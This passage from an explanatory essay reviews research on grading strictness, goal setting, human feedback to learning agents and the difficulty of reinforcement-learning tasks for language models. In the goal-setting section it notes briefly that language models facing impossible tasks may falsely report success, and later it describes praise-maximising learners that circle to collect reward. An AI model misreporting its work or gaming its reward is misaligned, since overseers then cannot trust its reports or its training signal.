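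With ten children per group, the size of these differences is very uncertain. The near-goal children may also have done better on the test partly because they had covered more of the material. Each type of subtraction took up six pages, so the average near-goal child had finished five of the seven types and the average distant-goal child had not quite finished four. Because the goals were numbers of pages to complete, the experiment supports frequent checkpoints but gives no reason to mark wrong answers more leniently.

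### When hard goals work

Many other experiments have found that hard goals raise performance. *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (Locke and Latham, 2002) summarises 35 years of this research. People with a specific, difficult goal did better than people told to do their best, by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations depending on the meta-analysis. Performance rose with the difficulty of the goal until people reached the limit of their ability or lost commitment to the goal.

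*The "Practical Significance" of Locke's Theory of Goal Setting* (Latham and Baldes, 1975) is a well-known study of logging crews who were loading their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight limit. After the researchers set a goal of 94%, the loads rose to around that level, though the crews got no extra pay. The crews already knew how to load a truck, so the goal only had to change how much effort they put in.

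A hard goal can lower performance while people are still learning a task. *Motivation and Cognitive Abilities* (Kanfer and Ackerman, 1989) reports on US Air Force recruits learning a simulated air traffic control task. Specific, difficult goals hurt the recruits' performance early in training but helped once they had practised. Kanfer and Ackerman argue that beginners need all their attention to work out what to do, and that a goal diverts some of it to checking their results.

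### Missing the goal by one word

People who miss a goal may also misreport what they did. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) asked students to make words from sets of seven letters over several short rounds. They told some students to do their best and gave others a goal of nine words per round. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 each time they reached it. The students checked their own work and reported their scores, but the researchers could later compare each report with the words the student had made.

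Students who had missed a goal were more likely to overstate their results than students who were doing their best, even when no money was at stake. They were especially likely to do so after a narrow miss. If the goal was nine words, a student with eight needed only one false claim to reach it.

Cadsby, Song and Tapon (2010) found much the same with a similar word task in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* They compared pay for reaching a target with pay per word and with prizes for the best performers. People cheated most when paid for reaching a target, and were more likely to cheat the closer they had come to it. This supports the original finding where money is involved, but provides little evidence about goals without rewards.

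Neither experiment measured learning, but a false report would still harm a learner, because the teacher would then give feedback on work the learner never did. The risk of false reports is greatest where the grader relies on the learner's own account or cannot check the result, and it also arises with language models that face impossible tasks. This risk is a reason to be careful with all-or-nothing targets, since a student who earns some credit for eight words has less to gain from claiming nine.

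### Grades and instructions

A pupil can learn from a letter grade how good the work was, but not how to improve it. Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis of feedback suggests this matters. Feedback with the correct solution had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for feedback without it. Feedback on how people had changed since earlier attempts, which is close to the current standard, averaged 0.55, compared with 0.28 for other feedback. Feedback designed to discourage had a slightly negative effect.

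Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, combined 435 studies and found an average effect of 0.48. Simple rewards and punishments averaged 0.24 and corrections 0.46. Feedback that also explained how to approach the task, and sometimes how to monitor one's own work, averaged 0.99. The studies differed in many other ways, so the gap between 0.24 and 0.99 probably overstates what a teacher would gain by adding an explanation. But the content of feedback seems to matter at least as much as its severity.

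Strict grades may therefore work mostly by prompting pupils to get more help and instruction. The extra time Florida parents spent on homework fits this explanation, as do the slightly better attendance under strict teachers and the worse attendance under North Carolina's easier scale. A language model in training cannot seek help this way, so the benefits of strict grading for pupils are weak evidence that strict scores would help a model.

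### A high final goal with near steps

The studies of strict teachers and the subtraction experiment conflict less than they seem to. The strict teachers required more knowledge for the same grade. Bandura and Schunk kept the final goal the same and changed how often a child could check her progress towards it. A teacher can do both by keeping a demanding final standard and setting near goals on the way.

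Latham and Seijts (1999) tested this most directly, in *The Effects of Proximal and Distal Goals on Performance on a Moderately Complex Task*. Participants played a business game in which they made toys for money and prices changed without warning. Those with only a high final goal earned less than those told to do their best. Those who also had near goals earned the most and were more confident. With only a final goal, a player in this game can follow a bad plan for a long time before noticing, but a player who misses a near goal learns of the problem early.

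The experiment was small. It shows that near steps can offset the drawbacks of a high final goal, but it can't show whether the final goal added anything to the steps, because it lacked a fourth group with only near goals. Applying the result to schools would also require a trial that varied the strictness of grades and the distance of goals separately, and included some pupils who could not reach the final standard.

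## Experiments on how people grade a learning machine

With a simulated learner, researchers can measure a grader's standard directly by showing every grader the same act and varying only what the learner did before. In schools, they have to infer a teacher's standard from years of records.

MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to teach a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. They told each person that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but made a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. People graded every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to treats.

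The researchers had fixed each dog's moves in advance. In the first two rounds, each dog behaved as they had described it. In the third, every dog took the alright route, so all the graders saw the same first step.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean grade | Median grade | Prediction of the current standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

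Under a fixed standard, all three groups would have given the step the same grade. But the current standard doesn't fit the results exactly either. An alright dog that repeats its usual step has got neither better nor worse, yet people punished it at least as much as a good dog that had slipped (the difference between these two groups could be due to chance). Perhaps they were annoyed that two rounds of training had changed nothing, or had started to expect the shortest route once the dog was avoiding the green squares.

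### Two ways to use a grade

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, which reads grades as advantages, on this finding. Many reinforcement learning algorithms have a component called a critic, which estimates how much better or worse an act turned out than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the person. After each grade f it changes the numbers θ that determine the policy by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

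where π(s, a) is the probability of the act, ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Dividing by the probability compensates for the fact that the learner tries its favourite acts more often. With preference scores, as in the three-act example, this changes the chosen act's score by α × f × (1 − π). If α is 0.1 and the act had a probability of 0.2, a grade of +4 raises its score by 0.32 and a grade of +1 raises it by 0.08.

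TAMER instead treats each grade as evidence of what an act is worth on a fixed scale, and picks the act with the highest estimate. This causes trouble when a trainer starts to praise less, because mild praise can lower the estimate for the right act. Suppose staying still is right and has an estimate of 8, while moving forward has an estimate of 5. The learner stays still, but the trainer now takes this for granted and gives only +1. If TAMER moves its estimate halfway towards the new grade, the estimate for staying still drops to 4.5 and the learner moves forward next time.

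MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure in a small wheeled robot. They rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw a pink ball, and then for moving forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward. This cannot happen under COACH, because any positive grade strengthens the act.

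The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned the three simple ones but not the two that combined earlier lessons. For one of those two, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then rewarded the whole sequence. One of the researchers did all the training, so this shows what COACH can do but is not a neutral comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the method to Deep COACH, which uses neural networks that learn from raw images in Minecraft.

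Neither TAMER nor COACH suits every grader. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, TAMER did well with right-or-wrong grades, struggled with advantages, and failed when the grades covered only immediate rewards, because it treats each grade as already accounting for later consequences. They also found that the original COACH gives distant rewards too much weight because it ignores the discount factor. In their example, one route is worth about 14 if later rewards count fully, and another is worth about 10 almost at once. The quicker route is better when the discount factor is below 0.6, but COACH would still learn the longer one. COACH should still converge if the grades really are advantages.

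### Praise as a message

A learner could also try to collect as much praise as possible. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) showed that people's grades would mislead such a learner. In the study, 39 people graded single steps by dogs that were learning to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Each step was graded on a scale from −1 to 1. For a six-step loop along the path and back through the garden, the grades added up to 1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A dog that maximised praise would keep circling and never enter the house, much like the simulated bicycle rider.

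Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise and punishment mainly to tell the learner which acts are right, but the graders differed in which steps they praised. Seventeen praised the correct steps and punished the others. Another seventeen praised any step that kept the dog on the path, even one that led away from the house. The second group may have been trying to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the whole route. If so, many graders set intermediate targets without being asked to.

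In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) repeated the task with a dog that improved over several days and then performed perfectly for seven more. Praise for correct steps fell steadily but was still around 0.43 at the end. If people had used only the current standard, it would have fallen to zero. This result and the punishment of the alright dog suggest that people use feedback to communicate both whether the act is right and whether the learner is getting better.

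The graders judged the dog's ability more accurately than its improvement. Their daily ratings correlated at 0.93 with its true ability, but their ratings of its improvement correlated at only 0.49 with its true improvement. That is a problem for the reachable standard, because a forecast of where a learner will end up depends on both its current ability and how fast it is improving.

In three further experiments, each with 180 people, the learners were real algorithms that responded to the grades. People easily taught the whole route to algorithms that treated a grade as a message about the right act. Algorithms that maximised praise learned to stay on the path, but often kept collecting praise there instead of going into the house. In the first of these experiments, Ho and colleagues found no sign that teachers reduced their praise to stop this. People also expect other people to respond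 to the message in a punishment. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

A language model in training also responds to the score, not to what the grader means by it. A model that gets one score for a finished answer has less opportunity than the dog to collect praise by going in circles, but the mismatch can still matter when intermediate steps are rewarded separately.

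### What a preference expresses

Most human feedback for language models is a choice between two answers, which makes the grader's standard harder to see. Researchers usually apply the reward model formula, but they disagree about what an attempt's score measures.

| Model of the grader | Score of an attempt |
|---|---|
| Reward collected | The sum of the rewards r during the attempt |
| Regret | The sum of Q*(s, a) − V*(s), the advantage of each act over the best policy |
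| Belief | The sum of Qᵇ(s, a) − Vᵇ(s), the advantage of each act over a policy b that the grader imagines |

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the regret model because the usual reward model ignores where an attempt leads. Suppose every step in a maze costs 1 point. One attempt goes two steps towards the exit and another goes two steps away. Both score −2, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer neither. But the second attempt has a regret of 4, because it wasted two steps and the learner needs two more to get back. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses an example with these numbers and predicts that readers will prefer the attempt with less regret.

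To test the models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which a van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They collected 1,812 preferences between short clips from 50 people. The regret model assigned a typical probability of 57% to the choices people made, compared with 54% for the reward model and 50% for guessing (converted from prediction errors of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). This advantage was small but useful, because programs trained with the regret model reached near-optimal play more often when they had few preferences to learn from.

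The regret model is a version of the ideal standard, because it assumes that the learner will play perfectly after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the belief model, which drops this assumption. The belief model gives the current standard if the grader imagines the learner's present policy, and the reachable standard if the grader imagines the policy after training. Kim and colleagues use a version of regret for language models that ranks answers to a given prompt in the same order as the belief model does when the grader imagines the present policy.

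### A safe act and a risky one

A small example shows how the models differ. A learner can choose a safe act, which gives no reward, or a risky act, which gives no reward at first but later brings either +10 or −10. In a version by Knox and colleagues, the outcome of the risky act is random. Suppose the chance of winning is 50% and a loss stays at −10. If a win brings +11, the risky act is worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 on average, and the learner should take it. If a win brings +9, the risky act is worth −0.5, and the learner should not. But somebody who compares only outcomes will rank a win above the safe result and the safe result above a loss in both cases, so these rankings alone cannot show whether the risk is worth taking.

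Dandekar and colleagues changed the example so that, as in the follow-up example, the result depends on the learner's own later choice instead of luck. If the learner chooses well with probability p, the risky act is worth 20p − 10, which is positive only if p is above 50%. Three models make different predictions about a grader who sees only the first step. The reward model predicts indifference, because neither act has paid anything yet. The regret model predicts a preference for the risky act, because an ideal learner always wins. Under the belief model, a grader who expects the learner to win 60% of the time values the risky act at +2 and prefers it, while one who expects 40% values it at −2 and prefers the safe act.

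Dandekar and colleagues define the grader's ideal belief about the learner, for a fixed set of comparisons, as one that leads the grader to the preferences that produce the best policy after training. This is very close to the reachable standard and, like the optimal reward problem, evaluates feedback by what this learner will do with it. If the learner can represent any policy and gets unlimited error-free preferences, the best belief is that it will play perfectly. When training data or the learner's abilities are limited, assuming perfection can lead to worse results.

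### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues give a limit on the damage. Let δ be the difference between the grader's belief about the value of one act and the ideal belief about it. Under their assumptions, the total reward after training falls short of the best attainable by at most

δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. The worst case is a learner that returns to the same situation at every step and loses δ each time, which adds up to δ(1 + γ + γ² + …). If the grader is wrong by 2 points and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 2 / 0.1 = 20. A tighter version takes into account how often the learner is in that situation. If it spends 5% of its time there, with later steps discounted, the limit drops to 1.

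The proof is weak where it uses δ, defined as a difference between two beliefs, to bound a difference between the actual values of acts under the trained policy. This step works if the ideal belief is accurate about that policy. Dandekar and colleagues describe the belief as accurate, but their definition requires only that it lead to the best preferences, which an inaccurate belief can also do.

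Suppose the grader in the safe-or-risky example expects the learner to win 51% of the time, but the learner will always lose. The payoff comes one step later and γ is 0.9, so the grader values the risky act at 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and prefers it to the safe act. A belief just under 50% would have reversed this preference and led to the best policy, so it counts as ideal under the definition. The difference δ is then only about 0.18, and the formula limits the loss to about 1.8. The real loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is above that limit. If the ideal belief must also be accurate, then under that belief the risky act is worth −9, so δ is 9.18 and the limit is 91.8. The formula now holds, but the limit is about ten times the real loss.

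Even after this repair, the result applies only to a learner with a separate entry for every situation and a grader whose only error is the mistaken belief. In a neural network, a wrong preference in one situation can also change behaviour in others, so a developer cannot use the formula to predict how much harm a grader's optimism will do.

### Mistaken beliefs in a grid world

Dandekar and colleagues also used a simulation to measure how much this lowers the learner's return. A learner crossed a grid of 49 squares with a goal worth 200 points and two cliffs with a penalty of 200. The researchers limited its ability with noise that training could not remove. At a noise level of 0.3, it moved at random 30% of the time. A simulated grader assumed some level of noise and compared attempts using the belief model, and the learner trained on these preferences. The table shows the average return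 over 20 runs with 95% intervals, and the best result in each column is in bold.

| Noise the grader assumed | True noise 0 | True noise 0.1 | True noise 0.3 | True noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.92 ± 0.05** | **3.11 ± 0.15** | −4.07 ± 0.21 | −8.45 ± 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 ± 0.07 | 1.47 ± 0.17 | −4.92 ± 0.22 | −10.91 ± 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 ± 0.05 | −0.88 ± 0.14 | **−3.70 ± 0.19** | −8.18 ± 0.26 |
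| 0.5 | 3.47 ± 0.06 | −0.32 ± 0.11 | −4.14 ± 0.22 | **−7.36 ± 0.25** |

The grader who knew the true noise level got the best result at three of the four levels. The exception was 0.1, where that grader got only 1.47 and one who assumed perfect play got 3.11. At 0.3 the grader who knew the noise level led by only 0.37, with an interval that overlapped slightly with that of the grader who assumed perfect play.

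Underestimating the learner lost more points than overestimating it. Treating a perfect learner as very noisy (0.5) lost 7.92 − 3.47 = 4.45 points, while treating a very noisy learner as perfect lost 8.45 − 7.36 = 1.09. A grader who always assumed perfect play would average −0.37 across the four columns, slightly better than the −0.42 of a grader who always knew the truth. The ideal standard was therefore the best choice in this grid for someone who has little idea how capable the learner will be.

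The harm from assuming the wrong noise level also rises and falls in a way that the theory does not explain. For the noisiest learner, assuming a noise level of 0.1 was worse than assuming none, although 0.1 is closer to the truth. The training method may have contributed, or the result may depend on where the cliffs are. One small grid cannot show whether underestimating the noise is usually worse than overestimating it, and a grid with more cliffs beside the short route might well reverse the result.

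### Videos of a safe car and an unsafe car

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people take a learner's ability into account when they grade it. They recruited 259 people to help improve a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well and overtake a slower car, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a fast manoeuvre and a more cautious one, such as overtaking a slow driver or staying behind. All the driving in these clips was legal and nothing went wrong, so a preference for caution could reflect doubt about what this car would do next time.

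People who had seen the crash chose caution more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we ignore ties, a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the unsafe video and 0.847 for the safe one). The study therefore shows that two opposite videos can lead graders to different choices, but not that either video changes what they would have chosen without it.

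The researchers also discarded much of the data. Only 146 people passed the attention checks, which included a clip of a crash and one of a car running a red light. They then dropped eight of these people at random to make three equal groups of 46, although their statistical test does not need equal groups. Of the remaining people's answers, they used only those given with extremely high confidence. Dandekar and colleagues defend this filter by arguing that unsure answers on such websites often come from people who are not paying attention.

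The confidence filter worries me more than the attention checks, because the videos could have changed which answers people felt sure about. Suppose the crash made people more confident in their cautious choices and less confident in their bold ones. The confident answers would then look more cautious even if nobody's preferences had changed. Analysing all the answers would show whether this happened.

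The crash may also have made people more cautious about driving in general. But people who had seen it wrote more critically about this car's skills, according to ratings by GPT-4. This supports the explanation that they doubted the car, though the video could have had both effects. Dandekar and colleagues did not train a car on the preferences, so the study does not show which group's advice was better. They recommend showing graders typical examples of the learner's present behaviour. Graders would then know more about its current ability, but would still have to guess how much it will improve.

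### Finished and unfinished answers

The driving clips ended mid-journey, so graders had to imagine the rest. But people who grade a language model often compare two finished answers to the same prompt. In that case, with no discounting, the three models of preference make the same predictions, as long as each act leads to a known next situation, as adding a word to a text does. The imagined values then act as potentials and cancel, as potential-based bonuses do when GRPO compares answers to one prompt. Knox and colleagues point this out for the regret model, and the same algebra applies to the belief model.

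The choice between the reward model and the regret model may therefore matter less for chatbots than for cars. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main method of tuning language models on preferences can be derived from either. A grader's forecast matters more for unfinished work, such as a plan, the first half of a proof or the early steps of a long software project.

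Graders can also be unsure whether a finished answer works. Someone who cannot check a long program has to guess, and is more likely to trust an ambitious design from a model they think is capable. The algebra assumes the grader can see what the answer is worth, so it does not rule out this effect. Neither the dog experiments nor the driving study tested it, because their graders could see every move.

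## Machine-learning experiments on the difficulty of training tasks

In much of mathematics and coding, a program can check whether an answer is right, so developers can keep the same standard of correctness while choosing which tasks the model practises. Researchers have disagreed since the early 1990s about whether a network should start with easy tasks.

### Starting small

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained small networks on sentences with relative clauses and subject-verb agreement. Training failed when a network had its full memory from the start, but succeeded when the memory began small and gradually grew. Elman's earlier conference paper, *Incremental Learning, or The Importance of Starting Small*, described a second remedy, keeping the network the same and introducing the complex sentences gradually. Elman suggested that children's limited memory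 might likewise help them learn language.

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, and again in a longer 1999 article, trained similar networks and came to the opposite conclusion, that starting with simple sentences was unnecessary and often slowed learning. The disadvantage grew when they made the artificial language more like English, for example by limiting which nouns could go with which verbs. They suspected that Elman's networks had failed on the full language because of technical settings, such as very small starting weights.

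The practice got its present name from *Curriculum Learning* (2009), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. They taught a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, and it made fewer errors if it spent the first half of training on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. In *Flexible shaping*, published the same year by Kai Krueger and Peter Dayan, a network had to remember a digit and a letter at once to respond correctly to the next letter. Teaching the parts of this task separately made learning faster, and the benefit was greater when the network had to remember things for longer.

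Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out when the order of examples matters. They scored every image's difficulty in advance, started training with a small set of images and added the rest on one of 180 schedules, with the easiest first, the hardest first or in random order. With the usual amount of training, no order did significantly better than showing every image from the start. Starting with the easiest images did help when they cut training to 5% or 1% of the usual number of steps, and when some labels were wrong. They also found that similar networks learn images in much the same order anyway, which may be why imposing an order adds so little.

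These classifiers received the correct label even for the images they got wrong, so they could still learn from hard images. In reinforcement learning, a learner that fails gets a low grade and no correct answer. The results on image classifiers are therefore weak evidence about how hard reinforcement-learning tasks should be.

### The 85% rule

A popular answer to the question of difficulty is that learners should succeed about 85% of the time. The figure comes from Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*. They considered a learner that sorts things into two classes, such as clouds of dots drifting left or right. Let Δ be the strength of the evidence, so that a larger Δ means an easier case, and let β be the learner's precision. The learner perceives Δ plus random noise with a spread of 1/β, and makes an error when the noise outweighs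 the evidence. The error rate is

ER = F(−βΔ),

where F(x) is the probability that the noise, measured in units of its own spread, falls below x. Learning means raising β. The error rate falls fastest as β rises when Δ × f(βΔ) is largest, where f is the bell curve that describes the noise.

If β is 1, this quantity is 0.176 for Δ = 0.5, 0.242 for Δ = 1 and 0.108 for Δ = 2, and the learner is right 69%, 84% and 98% of the time, respectively. The maximum is always at βΔ = 1, so a learner that doubles its precision should get evidence half as strong, and the best accuracy for learning stays at 84.13%. Wilson and colleagues round this to 85%. If the difficulty increases to keep βΔ at 1, precision grows with the square root of training time. If the difficulty stays fixed, the learner soon finds nearly every case easy and improves far more slowly.

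The best accuracy depends on the kind of noise assumed, and is 82% or 75% for two other kinds. The derivation also assumes that the learner improves by small steps that reduce its error rate. A learner that remembered every example and weighed all its evidence by the rules of probability would learn the same from a given set of examples in any order. Wilson and colleagues tested the rule only in simulations, with two simple networks and a model of how monkeys learn to judge motion.

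The 85% figure also applies to a choice between two options, where guessing is right half the time and a wrong answer reveals the right one. Neither is true when a language model writes out the solution to a mathematics problem, so the best success rate for training it has to be calculated differently.

### Groups that teach nothing

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses tasks for which a program scores each final answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO makes a group of attempts at each task and subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. In a group of eight, if all the attempts fail, each gets 0 − 0 = 0, and if all succeed, each gets 1 − 1 = 0, so the model learns nothing from the task in either case.

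A task's *pass rate*, p, is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. All eight attempts succeed with probability p⁸ and all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, so the chance of a mixed group is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Pass rate | Mixed group in 8 attempts | Mixed group in 64 attempts | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 0.09 |
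| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 8% | 47% | 0.0099 |

The last column is the variance of the grades, the average squared distance from their mean. The mean grade is p. A success lies 1 − p above it and happens with probability p, while a failure lies p below it and happens with probability 1 − p. The variance is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)[(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p).

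This is also the average size of the update for a very simple learner, whose success on the task depends on a single preference score. With large groups, a success gets a grade of 1 − p and moves the score up by that grade times 1 − p. A failure gets a grade of −p and moves the score by that grade times −p, also upwards. Weighting the two moves by how often they happen gives the same sum as before. A task with a 50% pass rate therefore moves this learner 25 times as far as one with a 1% pass rate. GRPO also divides the grades by their spread, √(p(1 − p)), which reduces the ratio to about 5, though a 50% pass rate still produces the largest update.

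### Filtering tasks by pass rate

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction on mathematics problems. The model, Qwen2.5-3B, made 16 attempts at each problem. The training program kept only problems whose pass rate fell within a chosen range, and drew new ones until it had a full batch. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

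| Problems kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 20.2 |
| All problems (plain GRPO) | 26.3 |
| Pass rate above 0% and below 100% | 27.3 |
| Between 20% and 80% | 29.8 |
| Between 30% and 70% | 30.1 |
| Between 40% and 60% | 29.9 |
| Only the easy or only the hard end removed | 23.8 to 25.9 |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the 30–70% filter raised the average from 39.6 to 41.8. Filtered training also passed plain GRPO's best result in fewer steps, in one case less than half as many. But the narrowest filter discarded so many attempts that it took longer overall. Filtering the problems once, before training, gained at most 2.1 points. A fixed filter goes out of date as the model improves, while one that uses the latest attempts keeps supplying problems of medium difficulty for the current model.

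The bottom row of the table is hard to explain. Removing only the problems that the model always failed lowered the average from 26.3 to 24.9, although the model learns almost nothing from them. One of the five benchmarks, from the American competition AIME, has so few problems that one more correct answer adds 0.7 points to the average, so differences of one or two points could be noise. The steady rise from 26.3 to about 30 is more convincing than any single comparison.

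Bae and colleagues also offer a proof that middling tasks are best, but it contains an error. They measure how much a model can learn from a task by the distance between the starting policy and the best policy, given a penalty for drifting away from the start. With β now standing for the strength of that penalty, they state that the distance is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²). For a pass rate of 50% and a β of 0.1, this lower bound is 12.5, but their own exact formula gives a distance of only 4.3. The exact distance is 6.7 for a pass rate of 10% and 5.3 for 1%, so by this measure the model can learn more from these harder tasks than from the middling one. The distance also measures how far the model could move, not how fast. The argument from mixed groups is a sounder reason to prefer middling tasks under GRPO.

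Several developers have described such filters in their technical reports. DAPO, an open training system that ByteDance and Tsinghua University released in 2025, discards tasks on which the model's attempts all pass or all fail, and samples new ones to replace them. When the team added this as the last of several changes, a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 42% to 50%. For Kimi k1.5, Moonshot AI chose problems in proportion to how often the model failed them, so a problem it failed 90% of the time came up nine times as often as one it failed 10% of the time. For Qwen3, Alibaba picked 3,995 problems that were as hard as possible but that the model could still learn from. These developers agree on dropping tasks the model can't learn from, but not on whether the remaining tasks should be of middling difficulty or harder.

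Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2026) looked for the edge of a model's competence in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with up to ten operations, so they knew exactly what each model had been trained on. Reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve only when it used problems slightly longer than the familiar ones, with 11 to 14 operations. Easier problems made the model more reliable without extending its range, and much longer ones gave it too few successes to learn from. Training at the best difficulty raised the share of longer problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts by up to 42 percentage points. This is good evidence that an edge exists, though it is much harder to locate in a large model trained on most of the internet.

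### Bringing hard tasks within reach

A developer can also make a hard task easier instead of discarding it. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this with hints in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, using a method called NuRL. Before training, they gave the model each question with its correct answer and had it explain why the answer was right, then reduce the explanation to a general hint about the knowledge needed. During training, if every attempt at a question failed, the program added the hint and the model tried again. One attempt in each new group still had no hint, which made it less likely that the whole group would succeed. The model got no hints in the final tests.

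General hints worked best. The more of the answer a hint gave away, the worse the model did afterwards, presumably because it could reach the answer without learning the method. Hints also worked better once ordinary training had stopped producing gains. Hints from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, improved on GRPO by up to 3.4 points, about twice the gain from hints written by the model being trained.

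In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) collected problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed 64 times in a row. They rewrote each problem in three forms, one with four possible answers, one with ten, and one with part of the answer filled in. Each problem started in the four-option form and moved to the next form when at least half of the attempts succeeded, ending with the original open question. Performance kept improving with this schedule, but levelled off with a fixed mixture of the four forms.

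On hard problems of this kind, the Qwen model's score rose from 0 to 10.1% and a Llama model's from 0 to 8.6%. Plain GRPO left the Llama model at 0, as the calculation for all-fail groups predicts, but raised the Qwen model to 6.4%. The Qwen model may have improved partly because 64 failures do not prove a pass rate of zero. A problem with a 1% pass rate fails 64 times in a row 53% of the time. Qwen models also sometimes improve when trained on random rewards, so results from them alone are weak evidence about any training method.

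Many of the problems that looked impossible may have been faulty. The model failed 8,922 problems 64 times each, and only 958 of these had a recorded answer that matched the majority answer of a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. Some of the others were incomplete, referred to missing figures or had wrong recorded answers. A pass rate of zero is therefore poor evidence that a problem is beyond a model's current ability, unless someone has checked the problem.

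In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) added a stronger model's help to the question. When a small Qwen3.5 model failed a question more than half the time, they included two solutions, a correct one from a 27-billion-parameter teacher and a wrong one from the small model, without saying which was which. In a second version, they listed the small model's wrong answers, labelled as wrong. They repeated hard questions until the model solved them at least half the time or newer ones displaced them. The small model always wrote its own answer, so it was never trained to copy the teacher's text.

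The table compares average scores for the three methods. They used different benchmarks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Method and model | Before training | Plain GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuRL, Llama 3.2 3B | 13.6 | 35.9 | 37.5 |
| NuRL, OctoThinker 3B | 26.5 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| NuRL, Qwen3 4B | 70.3 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| Cog-DRIFT, Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2 | 9.9 | 17.7 |
| Cog-DRIFT, Qwen3 4B | 35.9 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
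| Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization, Qwen3.5 0.8B | 41.0 | 43.8 | 50.3 |
| Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization, Qwen3.5 2B | 56.8 | 58.7 | 62.0 |

In the Cog-DRIFT experiments, plain GRPO on the hard problems left both models worse on average than no training. Training on tasks far out of reach can evidently harm a model as well as waste computation. The gains in the last two rows include whatever the small models learned from a much larger teacher, so they can't be attributed to difficulty alone. Repeating the hard questions without help accounts for 1.7 of the 6.5 points that the smallest model gained over plain GRPO.

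All three methods made the tasks easier without lowering the standard, as was the case with Terrace's pigeons and the pupils in level-matched classes. A hinted answer still had to be correct, and in Cog-DRIFT the model had to give the full answer, not just the letter of an option.

Matching the teaching to a model's level does not always help. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a large model rewrite a very small model's replies, then trained the small model to prefer the rewrites. The small model's conversation became more grammatical and coherent, but adapting the teacher's language to its ability added little. Contingent help similarly added little in the larger tutoring experiments.

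### Giving hard tasks more weight

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the main evidence against preferring tasks of middling difficulty. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the average pass rate, so going from 1% to 2% on one task counts for a fiftieth as much as going from 50% to 100% on another. The paper's method, MaxRL, optimizes the average logarithm of the pass rate, which counts the two improvements equally because each doubles the rate.

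MaxRL changes a single line of the algorithm. After subtracting the group's average grade, it divides by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its grade after subtraction is 15/16, or about 0.94. Ordinary training divides this by 16 and gets about 0.06, while MaxRL divides by 1 and keeps 0.94. If eight of the 16 succeed, MaxRL's weights are only twice the ordinary ones.

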